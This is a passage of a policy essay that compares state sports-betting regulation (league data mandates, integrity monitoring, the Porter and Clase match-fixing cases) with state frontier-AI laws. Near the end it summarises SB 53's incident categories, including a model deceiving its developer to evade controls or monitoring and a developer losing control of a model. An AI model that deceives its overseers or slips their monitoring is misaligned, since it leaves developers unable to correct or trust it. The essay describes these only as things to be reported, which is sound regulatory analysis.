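Federal law also accounts for some of the uniformity. New York's statute and the Massachusetts rules both provide, in nearly the same words, that the route that data take between a phone and a server does not determine where a bet occurs. Massachusetts attributes this principle to the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which remained in force after the Court struck down PASPA.

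### Why two companies lead

In August 2023, FanDuel had 39.3 percent of the US sports betting market and DraftKings had 34.1 percent, according to Eilers & Krejcik Gaming research reported in Front Office Sports' *DraftKings Takes Market Share Lead in U.S. Online Gambling*. Those shares are three years old, but the two companies still lead. Eilers & Krejcik's *U.S. Sports Betting Market Monitor* (2026) calls them a duopoly and finds the performance gap between them shrinking. The firm's testers also ranked their apps first and second in the first half of 2026, and Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings, FanDuel Remain Top US Sports Betting Products* says these rankings have tended to match later market shares.

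The patchwork may contribute to this concentration. Each state adds fees, investigations, tests and reporting duties, and a large operator can spread their cost over more bets. If its partner passed on the whole $350,000 licence fee and retainer, a company with $5 million of annual revenue in New Jersey would pay 7 percent of that revenue. FanDuel, which earned $966 million there in 2024 from sports betting and casino games, would pay less than 0.04 percent.

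Even so, the official fees are small next to what the leading companies spend on winning customers. If all 33 states that have authorized online betting charged as much as New Jersey, a company would pay about $12 million in fees. Staff, testing and partners' fees would raise the cost of entering every state well above that, and New York's $25 million fee is a serious obstacle by itself. But PENN Entertainment, already an established casino company, made a $2 billion deal with the broadcaster ESPN to reach its audience by launching a rival sportsbook under ESPN's name.

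FanDuel and DraftKings already had customers from daily fantasy sports when they got their betting licences. In daily fantasy sports, people pick teams of real athletes and win prizes based on the athletes' statistics. FanDuel started offering these contests in 2009, according to CBS Sports' *FanDuel vs. DraftKings*. When a state legalized betting, the two companies could offer it to sports fans who already knew their apps. Front Office Sports' *ESPN, PENN Entertainment Looking To Break Sports Betting's Duopoly* attributes their joint lead to this existing presence and to heavy spending on marketing.

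New Jersey offers some evidence for that explanation, because it limited entry less tightly than New York and gave local casinos a legal advantage. In 2016, before sports betting was legal, casinos and their affiliates took about 70 percent of the state's online gambling revenue. According to Glaum and Yeoman's figures, their share had fallen below 14 percent by 2024, when the market was much larger and included online sports betting. FanDuel and DraftKings together took 51 percent, and BetMGM, a joint venture half owned by a casino group, took another 18 percent. The casinos still controlled access to the market, but most of the revenue went to companies that were better at attracting customers online.

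Fixed costs and advertising also reinforce each other, because a national television advertisement is worth more to an operator that can serve viewers in 30 states than to one that can serve them in three. The cost of complying with fifty sets of rules therefore probably explains why few small companies compete nationally, but advertising and fantasy sports better explain why these two companies lead.

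This suggests that differing state AI rules could burden small developers without being the main cause of market concentration. New York's RAISE Act limits that burden by exempting smaller developers from its heaviest requirements, whereas a small betting company goes through much the same licensing process as FanDuel.

### Registration, audits and standards for AI

No state requires developers to obtain a licence based on a frontier model's safety. New York has come closest in form. Once in force, its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs.

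That prohibition resembles a licensing rule, but the statement mainly identifies the company. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must also give their addresses and contacts, and renew the statement every two years. Separate provisions require them to publish safety information. The act does not expressly let the regulator reject a complete statement because a model seems dangerous, so the process is closer to registration than to New Jersey's approval before launch.

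The penalty for failing to file is also small for companies of this size. After a hearing, the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can charge $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large." The attorney general can seek larger penalties for some of the same failures.

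Like New Jersey's retainer, the assessment pays for supervision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's frontier law has no such charge. A regulator with dedicated funding is less exposed to budget cuts, but it depends on a few large companies for that money.

The RAISE bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passage. The Illinois law and the federal draft of June 2026 include outside audits. California's SB 813 of 2025 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

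New Jersey's security assessments suggest how a state could supervise such auditors without doing the audits itself. A developer that can choose any auditor and set the audit's scope can pick a lenient auditor or exclude the riskiest part of its business. In New Jersey, the operator chooses the assessor and proposes the scope, but the state can reject either. A state AI regulator could use the same rule if it had staff who could tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

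Other AI laws encourage companies to follow a standard without requiring certification. Texas's TRAIGA offers a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Colorado's original AI Act, since repealed, contained a similar defense. The NIST framework is voluntary and describes how companies can identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems.

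GLI-33 is easier to apply than NIST's guidance because it contains many requirements that a laboratory can test directly, such as whether a system repeats the location check after 30 minutes. Two experts could read the same company's risk assessment and disagree over whether it had managed a risk adequately. Following NIST's guidance may help a company defend itself after something goes wrong, but it gives a regulator much less assurance beforehand than a laboratory certificate for a betting system.

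One provision of the RAISE Act, limited to incident reporting, works more like the adoption of GLI-33. The state office may designate a federal rule or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to New York's own reporting rule or stricter. A developer can then meet New York's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal version and sending the state copies of its reports. A developer that makes this declaration but fails to follow the federal version violates New York law. A state can reduce duplication this way without waiting for Congress to preempt its law.

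States are also copying one another's AI statutes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it adopts some of California's key definitions. The act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Morrison Foerster expects this to ease compliance for companies subject to both laws (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Such copying can produce similar duties in several states, but AI regulators still lack a detailed common test like the one GLI gave betting regulators within three months of *Murphy*.

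### Keeping out a sportsbook and keeping out a model

A licensed operator can check a customer's location each time the customer bets. It already has to verify the customer's identity and handle deposits and payouts, and it has a strong reason to comply because it could lose a valuable licence for a serious violation. New York also requires the server that accepts mobile bets to be located in a licensed casino, so regulators can inspect it within the state.

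These controls do much less against companies that never wanted a licence. The American Gaming Association estimates that 31.9 percent of all money wagered in the US goes to illegal and unregulated gambling, according to Blask, a gambling data company. The estimate covers casino games as well as sports, and the association represents licensed companies that compete with these businesses. Even if the true share is lower, states have clearly not kept illegal betting out. They can mainly stop lawful companies from operating where those companies lack permission.

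An AI developer could use similar technology to block New Yorkers from its own chatbot. Blocking them would be harder when another company builds the model into a product, because the developer may see only requests from that company's servers and not the user's location. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, people can download the model and run it on their own computers. After the download, the developer has no further transaction in which to check a user's location.

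Blocking local users would also do little about the catastrophic risks that the RAISE Act covers. Preventing New Yorkers from betting at home protects them from losing money on those bets, but preventing them from using a model would not stop someone in another state from using it to attack a New York hospital's computers. To reduce that risk, the state has to influence how the developer builds and secures the model everywhere.

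The RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. In practice, its effect depends on large developers wanting to do business in the state, and most have customers there they would not want to lose. New York would have much less influence over a foreign developer that had no office or paying customers in the state and put its model online for anyone to download.

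## Data-sharing: official league data in Tennessee and Illinois

Operators need game data to settle bets, and the sports leagues wanted to earn money from that need. They first asked states for a share of every bet. When legislatures refused, the leagues asked them to make operators buy official league data, meaning statistics from the league or its chosen distributor. Tennessee and Illinois passed such mandates in 2019, and Tennessee repealed its mandate in 2023.

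### The integrity fee

In early 2018, a few months before the *Murphy* ruling, the National Basketball Association (NBA) and Major League Baseball began asking in Indiana for what they called an integrity fee. According to Legal Sports Report's *Bill Sponsor Calls Integrity Fee ‘Moving Part’ In NY Sports Betting Legislation*, the NBA then asked the New York Senate for 1 percent of handle (the total amount bet).

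A fee of 1 percent of handle takes much more than 1 percent of an operator's revenue, because most of the handle goes back to winning bettors. If customers bet $100 million and the operator's hold is 5 percent, a $1 million fee takes 20 percent of its $5 million in revenue. In 2024 the national hold was about 9.5 percent, by Mack's figures, so the fee would have taken about 10.5 percent of revenue. Applied to every bet in the country that year, it would have come to nearly $1.5 billion, about half of what states and localities collected in betting taxes. Operators would have owed it even in months when their customers won more than they lost.

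*New York mulls paying league fees for sports betting* (Odato, 2018) reported that by August 2018 the NBA had cut its request to 0.25 percent, and that baseball and professional golf each wanted the same. An NBA executive expected this to bring the league about $7 million a year from New York, which implies about $2.8 billion a year in basketball bets there. A later New York bill offered the leagues 0.2 percent.

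The fee's name implied that the money would protect games from corruption. But Legal Sports Report's 2023 opinion column *So About That Talk Of ‘Commercially Reasonable’ Official League Data* objects that the leagues never fully explained how much they would spend on that protection. Odato noted that the NBA's share could help raise the salary cap, the limit on what teams pay their players. The leagues also stood to gain without a fee, since casinos would promote their games. The sponsor of the 0.2 percent bill pointed out that Nevada and New Jersey already had legal betting and paid the leagues nothing. According to the column, the leagues did not persuade lawmakers anywhere.

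Federal courts have also rejected the leagues' claims to own the results of games, so anyone may watch a game and record the score. But a league can still sell faster data to operators that take bets during play. These operators have to change their odds after every pitch or down, and if their data arrive late, a spectator in the stadium can bet on a play that is already over. The leagues' next request to the states focused on this kind of betting.

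### What the mandates covered

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Sports Gaming Act* (2019) required operators to use only official league data for live betting, which it defined as betting after a game starts at odds that change in real time. The Illinois mandate covers more types of bets. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Definitions*, a tier 1 bet is one placed before the game that depends only on the final score or outcome, and every other bet is tier 2. Operators may settle tier 1 bets with data from any source, but a league can require them to use its official data for tier 2.

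Suppose someone bets before kickoff that a quarterback will throw for more than 250 yards. Tennessee's mandate did not cover this bet because the game had not started, but Illinois classifies it as a tier 2 bet. Both laws covered a bet at halftime on which team will win.

Tennessee's mandate applied automatically. In Illinois, under the General Assembly's *Sports wagering authorized*, a league based in the United States must first notify the state's gaming board that it wants to supply data. Operators then have 30 days to switch to the league's data. They may use another source for any type of bet that the official feed does not cover.

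Both states also excused an operator that could show the league was not offering its data on "commercially reasonable terms." Tennessee's statute did not define the phrase and left the decision to the regulator. Under the Illinois Gaming Board's *Commercial Reasonableness* rule, the operator files a petition with a copy of the contract or offer, and the data seller has 21 days to answer. An administrative law judge holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the board decides. The judge and the board consider whether the terms are anticompetitive, economically unfeasible or against the state's public interest.

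The operator has the burden of proof. If it loses, it normally pays the board's costs, but the two sides share them if the board finds that the operator acted in good faith. These rules could deter a small company from bringing a case. But an operator may use any data while its case is pending, which gives the seller a reason to settle.

Other states tried different tests. Maryland's regulator considers whether another authorized source offers the data, what operators pay for data inside and outside the state, how reliable the data are, and any other information it asks for. Legal Sports Report's *Official League Data Gets Messy In Maryland Sports Betting Regulations* argues that nobody can measure these factors, which leaves small operators little hope of a successful challenge. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* limits the delay by giving the commission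 120 days to decide.

### Who sells the data, and who has to buy it

The leagues sell official data through a few distributors. The National Football League (NFL) made Genius Sports its exclusive distributor in 2021, so an operator that dislikes the price of official NFL data cannot buy it from another distributor. The NFL has said that Genius supplies official data to over 98 percent of the legal US betting market. Sportradar has exclusive rights to distribute baseball's fastest official data and took over another distributor, IMG Arena, in November 2025.

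Vixio's *U.S. Sports Leagues Remain High On Official Data Value As Pushback Begins* (2023) found that operators bought most official data through private contracts and that the leagues had hardly used the legal mandates. No league had invoked Michigan's mandate, and none of the four major leagues had sought approval to supply data in Arizona. In Illinois, Genius Sports and IMG Arena had applied for licences to sell official data, but their applications had not progressed since 2021.

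Illinois law also gives leagues a reason not to trigger its mandate. A distributor needs a state licence only if operators have to use its data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Tier 2 official league data provider license* (2019) bases the fee for the first three-year licence on first-year sales. A company that sells $500,000 of data pays $30,000, or 6 percent of its sales, while one that sells $2.1 million pays $500,000, or about 24 percent. The Illinois Gaming Board's *Duties of Official League Data Providers* also requires a licensed distributor to give the board its contracts with leagues and operators. If a league's distributor already has contracts with most operators, triggering the mandate adds few customers and exposes the distributor to a fee and to the board's scrutiny of its prices.

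Vixio counted at least eight states with an official league data mandate in March 2023, including Tennessee. Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026) lists 39 states with legal sports betting, so at most 31 have never had a mandate. According to the State Bar of Nevada's *12 Common Denominators*, the first states to legalize sports betting all refused to impose one because they feared that the leagues' monopoly would give the leagues too much power over operators.

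The mandates probably made little difference to how accurately operators settled bets, because nearly all operators used official data anyway. According to Vixio, an NFL executive said at a conference in March 2023 that "almost 100 percent" of the market used the league's data, and a baseball executive there could not name a sportsbook that didn't use official data. Both were describing a product they sell, but if they were right, accuracy could differ little between states with and without a mandate. Any effect is more likely to be on what small operators pay.

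### Why Tennessee repealed its mandate

In early 2023 two smaller operators, SuperBook and Betly, told Tennessee's regulator that Genius Sports was not offering NFL data on commercially reasonable terms. SuperBook wrote that buying the data would hurt its finances while doing little or nothing for bettors. Legal Sports Report's *TN Sports Betting Official League Data Dispute Looming* describes this as the first time an operator had publicly made such a claim. Both companies used unofficial data in the meantime.

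The council that regulated betting did not want to decide the dispute. Its chairman urged the companies to settle and suggested that the larger sportsbooks could afford the data more easily because they took more bets. Tom Lee, a member, said "there's not much we can say to the NFL." The council could let an operator use other data, but it could not tell the league what to charge. The council soon referred the question to the legislature. Its executive director suggested repealing the mandate and letting the market determine what was reasonable.

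The leagues lobbied to keep the official data requirement. Republican Representative Johnny Garrett proposed a compromise under which operators would have to use official data only if a league asked for it, as in other states. He argued that unofficial data might be inaccurate. Vixio's *Sports Leagues Lose Lobbying Battle Over Tennessee Official Data* (2023) reports that a House subcommittee rejected the amendment and that the full House passed the repeal 75 to 7 on April 21. Republican Representative Andrew Farmer, who led the bill in the House, said that the state should not have to judge the terms of contracts between private companies. Operators still had to use accurate, verifiable data, but they could combine several sources. The Legal Sports Report column had argued that this could improve accuracy, since an error in one feed would stand out against the others.

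The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 475* (2023) ended the state's official league data mandate on July 1. It also replaced the state's 20 percent tax on betting revenue with a 1.85 percent tax on handle. At a hold of 9.5 percent, the new tax takes about 19.5 percent of revenue, so the state's share hardly changed. The new rate is almost twice the percentage of handle that the NBA first sought in New York, but the money goes to the state rather than to the leagues.

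### Self-exclusion lists and betting records

States did much less to share data that could protect bettors. Tennessee's 2019 act let people who had trouble controlling their gambling, like any other bettors, ask an operator to block them, which is called self-exclusion, or to limit how much time and money they spent. At the bettor's request, the operator could send these restrictions to the regulator to pass on to the state's other operators, but the act did not provide for sending them to regulators in other states. Someone who self-excluded in Tennessee and then crossed into Virginia might have to do so again there, unless an operator chose to apply its block in every state.

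The National Council on Problem Gambling's *U.S. States Online Sports Betting Regulations* (2024) compares the responsible gambling rules of 30 states and the District of Columbia, with a separate chapter for each. To link their self-exclusion lists, regulators would have to agree on how to match people's identities, how long a block lasts and who may see the names. They would also be asking operators to pay for a system that turns away customers, whereas operators buy official data because it lets them offer more bets.

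Surveys can ask people what they remember losing, but an operator's records show every bet. A researcher could use them to check whether customers bet more after a loss, or how much of the revenue comes from a small number of people. Tennessee's act required operators to send the regulator details of each bet in real time, including the bettor, amount, time, place and outcome. A league could require operators to send it the same information about bets on its own games, sometimes without names, but could use it only to protect the integrity of the sport. The act gave researchers no right to any of these records, and a league could not have shared its copy with them for a study of addiction.

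Payment therefore cannot explain every exchange of data. The act required operators to supply betting records to the leagues but did not require the leagues to pay for them. The 2023 repeal left that duty in place, though it ended the requirement that operators buy the leagues' statistics. This suggests that companies will share data voluntarily when they can profit from it, but that otherwise the law must specify who has to supply the data and who has a right to receive it.

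### What frontier developers publish and file

State laws on frontier AI impose this kind of unpaid duty. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must cover how the company identifies and reduces these risks, who is responsible for them, and how it protects its systems from attack. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models.

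Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to ZwillGen, the report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They can meet these requirements by publishing a system card, the technical document many developers already release with a new model.

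Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers must send catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents, but the public cannot obtain those reports under the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

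Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of these exceptions are necessary, since a full account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous. But the developer decides what to remove, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing test result would have helped a competitor or merely embarrassed the company. By contrast, the Illinois board that regulates betting receives data distributors' contracts, so it can check the prices even if the public cannot.

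New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish similar safety information. Because New York adopted some of California's key definitions, a developer can probably write one framework for both states if it includes everything both laws require. The filings are harder to combine because the ownership and contact statement goes to New York's new office, while the risk assessments go to California's emergency agency. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California.

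Unlike a state self-exclusion list, a framework published on a company's website reaches people in every state. If New York required a detail that California allowed developers to leave out, Californians would see it too. A stricter disclosure rule in one state can therefore inform the whole country without an agreement between regulators. Confidential filings are not shared this way, so another state may have to ask for them or pass its own law.

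AI developers have commercial reasons to publish some safety information, since customers want to know what a model can do and how far they can trust it. They have less reason to publish results that make a model look dangerous or to give independent researchers access to usage records. The history of sports betting suggests states will have to require that information explicitly if they want it. Paying an outside supplier would not be enough by itself. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will create a market for safety assessments, but developers will be the auditors' customers. The public will learn what auditors find only if the law requires someone to publish it.

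## Integrity monitoring: the Jontay Porter and Emmanuel Clase cases

Competing sportsbooks keep most of their data to themselves, but they warn one another about bets that look corrupt. The warnings pass through integrity monitors, firms or associations that look for signs of match-fixing in betting data and alert regulators, leagues and operators. Such warnings preceded two federal criminal cases, one involving the basketball player Jontay Porter and the other the baseball pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz.

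### How an alert travels

An alert usually starts with an operator's traders, who set the odds and know how much money each kind of bet normally attracts. Few people bet on whether a particular pitch will be a ball, so thousands of dollars on one side of that bet will stand out. The traders can lower the betting limit or stop taking bets. But they often can't tell from their own records alone whether a customer knows about a fix or just has a hunch.

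New Jersey's betting regulations require an operator to report unusual betting to an independent integrity monitor, which passes the report to the other operators it works with. Those operators must check their records and tell the monitor whether they have seen similar betting. If the monitor concludes that the betting is suspicious and not just unusual, it must immediately notify the operators, the other monitors and the state's Division of Gaming Enforcement. Operators may then suspend betting on the event, but need the division's approval to cancel bets already accepted.

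Other states word these duties differently, and some also require operators to inform the league. The league largely decides what to do with the information. It can question and suspend a player under its own rules, but it has to go to the police or the FBI to have his home searched or his phone seized.

### Two early exits

Porter played for the Toronto Raptors on a two-way contract, a lower-paid arrangement for players who move between an NBA team and the development league. He owed large gambling debts to some of the people who later bet on him, according to *Brooklyn Man Arrested for Illegal Sports Betting Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. They encouraged him to clear the debts by leaving games early.

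The scheme relied on prop bets, which are bets on something within a game, such as one player's statistics, rather than on its result. A sportsbook sets a number, and the customer bets that the player will finish over or under it. Before the Raptors played the Los Angeles Clippers on January 26, 2024, the numbers for Porter in one set of these bets were 5.5 points, 4.5 rebounds and 1.5 assists. He played for four minutes, complained of an eye injury and left with no points, three rebounds and one assist. A relative of one conspirator had bet $10,000 on a parlay of Porter unders and collected $85,000. A conspirator turned $7,000 into $40,250 the same way.

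On March 20 Porter left a game against Sacramento after less than three minutes, saying he felt ill. The bettors had agreed on the plan in a group chat and met at an Atlantic City casino to bet. One of them bet $80,000 on a parlay that would have won $1.1 million, but the sportsbook froze the bet and did not pay it, according to Michigan Public's *NBA bans Jontay Porter after gambling probe shows he shared information* (2024). Prosecutors put the group's profits from that game at over $1 million, which makes sense only if the figure includes winnings the bettors never received.

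Licensed operators and an integrity monitor told the NBA about the unusual betting on the March game. The league banned Porter for life on April 17, four weeks after the game. It also found that he had placed at least 13 bets on NBA games through another person's account, wagering $54,094 in total for a net profit of $21,965. He did not play in any of those games, but one of his losing parlays included a bet against the Raptors.

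Porter later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On3's *Former NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty to conspiracy* reported that he could face up to about four years in prison, and CBS Sports' *Ex-NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty for wire fraud after betting scandal* put his expected fines and restitution at $456,000. Long Phi Pham, who had been promised about 24 percent of the March profits, pleaded guilty to the same offense that October, according to Peltz (2024), *Man pleads guilty in betting scheme that ensnared ex-NBA player Jontay Porter*.

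The system worked quickly in March, when one very large bet on a little-known player exposed the scheme, but less well in January. The NBA traces its investigation to the March alerts, 54 days after the first game, and by then sportsbooks had paid the January bets. Porter's own betting may have been an even earlier sign. Sports Illustrated's *Inside the ‘Double Life’ of Jontay Porter* (2026) describes a gambling addiction that made him the single biggest bettor on FanDuel. If FanDuel knew the money was his, it had evidence that an athlete had a serious gambling problem, but a search for suspicious bets on games would not necessarily have found it.

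### Eighteen pitches

Clase was a three-time All-Star relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, and Ortiz was a starting pitcher on the same team. In June 2025 the monitoring firm IC360 alerted sportsbooks about two of Ortiz's pitches, according to ESPN reporting summarized in Phillips's *Luis Ortiz Gambling Investigation Sparked by Two Individual Pitches*. On June 15 and June 27, bettors in Ohio, New York and New Jersey had wagered unusual sums on his first pitch of an inning being a ball or hitting the batter. Both pitches were sliders well outside the strike zone. The alert covered the June 27 game and went out that month, so IC360 sent it within three days.

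FanDuel had also flagged the betting on the second pitch, and Major League Baseball (MLB) began investigating within days, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), which compiles reporting from ESPN, USA Today and other outlets. MLB put Ortiz on leave on July 3. The FBI took both men's phones on July 11, and Clase's leave began on July 28.

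An indictment unsealed that November alleged that the scheme began long before the alert. In *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, said Clase had been arranging pitches with bettors since about May 2023. The bettors allegedly won at least $400,000 by betting on the speed and type of particular pitches, sometimes after coordinating with him during the game. Prosecutors alleged that Ortiz joined in June 2025 and that his two pitches brought the bettors at least $60,000. The bettors allegedly agreed to pay each pitcher $5,000 for the first pitch and $7,000 for the second.

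Both men pleaded not guilty. At trial, Clase's lawyer argued that a con man had placed the bets without Clase's knowledge, and defense lawyers attributed the pitches to scouting and strategy. A prosecutor replied that "a pitch can be both strategically sound and fixed." Bo Naylor, who caught seven of Clase's 18 disputed pitches, testified that he noticed nothing unusual about them. ABC News' *Ex-Cleveland Guardians catcher Bo Naylor testifies he didn't know gamblers bet* (2026) reports that Naylor did not know anyone could bet on a single pitch until the criminal case.

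On December 7, 2026, the jury convicted Clase on all four counts: two wire fraud conspiracies, conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery, and money laundering conspiracy. It convicted Ortiz of money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the other three charges, the Associated Press reported in *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The judge has not set a sentencing date. Federal guidelines suggest up to nine years in prison, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Inquisitr cites.

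The monitors' alert concerned Ortiz's pitches, yet the jury acquitted him of conspiring to fix anything and convicted his teammate Clase, whose pitches the alert had not mentioned. Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) points out that the jurors did not have to decide whether each of Clase's 18 pitches was rigged. The betting data gave investigators a reason to look, but prosecutors then relied heavily on messages and money transfers, including a text Ortiz's wife sent him hours after the June 27 game, telling him to delete everything.

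Prosecutors say bettors also bet on Clase's pitches for two years before a warning about someone else led investigators to him. The delay does not seem to be due to small bets. If the bettors won all of the $400,000 on the 18 pitches, they won an average of about $22,000 per pitch. Fox Sports' *A closer look at the pitches by Clase, Ortiz* lists bets of about $13,000 and $18,000 on the two pitches by Ortiz. Clase's associates may have divided their bets among more accounts or chosen markets where such sums attracted less attention.

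### Limits on the bets

After each case, leagues and operators reduced what people could bet on. Before the 2024–25 season the NBA's betting partners agreed to stop offering unders on players with two-way contracts like Porter's. A player can guarantee an under by leaving the game, and someone on a small salary has less to lose by doing so.

After the Clase and Ortiz indictment, MLB's authorized operators, including FanDuel and DraftKings, agreed to cap bets on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays, Front Office Sports reported. Under that cap, the $18,000 wagered on Ortiz's second pitch would have required at least 90 bets. Prosecutors said the bettors made about $19,000 on that pitch and had promised the two pitchers $14,000. At similar odds a $200 bet wins about $210, so the bettors would have needed 67 winning bets to cover the bribes. They could still recruit enough people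 to place those bets, but each would be another potential witness.

The cap makes a fixed pitch less profitable but no harder to throw. InGame calls single-pitch bets an integrity risk because one player can determine the result alone. Defector blames the spread of prop betting itself for fans' distrust of what they see on the field. A complete ban on single-pitch bets would address that objection better than a cap, but it would also remove the legal market in which FanDuel noticed the betting on Ortiz.

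Private companies agreed on these limits among themselves and can change them without legislation. States have acted mainly to protect college athletes, who are often unpaid or poorly paid and may live on campus alongside people betting on them. In 2024 Ohio, Maryland and Louisiana banned prop bets on individual college players at the NCAA's urging. Some other states bar these bets only for players on local college teams, and some still allow them.

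A state ban does little to protect athletes in that state if operators elsewhere can offer the same bets. An Ohio ban mostly stops Ohioans from betting on an Ohio State player's rebounds. Someone in another state may still be able to make that bet, and can pressure the player online as easily as a bettor in Columbus could. National leagues can avoid this problem because they negotiate with operators that do business across the country, but the NCAA has much less control over those companies.

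### Exposure or opportunity

Supporters of legal betting can point to the Porter case as proof that legal markets expose corruption. When he banned Porter, NBA commissioner Adam Silver said that legal betting "creates transparency that helps identify suspicious or abnormal activity." An illegal bookmaker who noticed the same bets might have refused to pay, but would have had little reason to call the league. But in the same statement, Silver questioned whether existing rules were adequate, including those on the types of bets operators offer.

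Prosecutors in a later college basketball case said that the growth of legal betting had instead helped fixers avoid detection by letting them spread their bets widely, according to The Daily Signal's *US Charges 26 People With Rigging College, Chinese Basketball Games*. Having more operators gives monitors more data to compare, but it can also make rigged games harder to detect. The prosecutors alleged that the fixers recruited 39 players on more than 17 top-division teams and bet millions of dollars on the rigged games. One fixer, Jalen Smith, has received a six-year prison sentence, Rybaltowski (2026) reported in *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*, and several other major cases are due in 2027.

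Counting scandals or alerts cannot settle the argument, because both counts rise if either corruption increases or detection improves. A useful comparison would track the number of alerts per thousand betting markets over several years, with the same operators reporting and the monitors applying the same test. Monitors may have the data, but they mostly keep their alerts confidential.

Researchers could avoid the reporting problem by using records of play. Baseball tracks the location of every pitch, so a researcher could check whether first pitches far outside the strike zone became more common after sportsbooks began taking bets on them, and only in innings where people could bet. An increase limited to those innings would suggest that the bets had created new corruption. If the rate was just as high earlier, legal betting probably did not cause it. However, 18 bad pitches in two years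 would be too few to detect among the hundreds of thousands that pitchers throw each season. The test would work better for players leaving basketball games early, which is rarer.

Comparing states that legalized betting at different times would be less useful for studying manipulation by players than for studying harm to bettors. A game in a state without legal betting can still attract bets from 30 other states, so its players face the same temptation.

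Whether legal betting creates cheating or only exposes it probably depends on the kind of bet. In the college case, players are accused of point shaving, which means keeping the score within a margin that suits gamblers. Players did that long before 2018, and legal betting may have helped expose it. But nobody has much reason to pay a pitcher to throw a single deliberate ball unless a bookmaker will take a large bet on it, and Clase's associates found licensed companies that would. FanDuel's alert helped expose this kind of cheating, but the legal market had made it profitable.

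Criminal charges can also come years after an alert. IC360 flagged prop bets on the NBA player Terry Rozier about two years before the Ortiz alert, according to ESPN reporting cited by InGame. Federal prosecutors charged Rozier in October 2025 with taking part in a scheme to rig bets, and he pleaded not guilty.

### Reporting an AI incident

The "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report under California's SB 53 fall into four categories:

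- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

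Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law limits this to certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act shares key definitions with SB 53, so developers should have to report much the same events there.

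Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Betting regulators set a much lower threshold. Operators in New Jersey have to report unusual betting before anyone knows whether the game was fixed, and most of it may turn out to be innocent. An AI rule that covered near misses would also produce false alarms, and the state would need enough staff to sort through them, but the rule would give the state a chance to act before people were hurt.

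Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it in California, compared with 72 hours in New York, but California's deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to its new AI office. In urgent cases, California lets developers notify any suitable authority, including the police.

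California's attorney general and emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. California's statute does not set up any exchange with regulators in other states, and neither California nor New York requires officials to warn competing developers. In New Jersey, a betting operator's report goes to its competitors almost at once so that they can check their records.

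Outsiders have little evidence yet of how well the system works. New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect. In California, the attorney general can already seek up to $1 million per violation, but the reports are confidential. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary with identifying details removed. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether developers have had no incidents or have failed to report them.

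### Who else would see it

Several betting companies noticed the wagers on Ortiz because the bettors had spread them across companies. Some misuse of AI would also involve more than one company. A criminal might use one developer's model to write deceptive emails and another's to find weaknesses in a hospital's network. Each developer would see only part of the plan, but a shared alert could lead both to search their records. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, have agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The forum is the nearest equivalent to an integrity monitor, but the agreement is private and no state regulator supervises the exchange.

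Companies that build a model into their own products could also notice misuse, since they know their customers and the developer often does not. A cloud provider can see unusual payments or heavy use of its computers, though it normally does not look at what customers do with them. A hospital would know that it had been attacked, but might never learn which model had helped the attacker.

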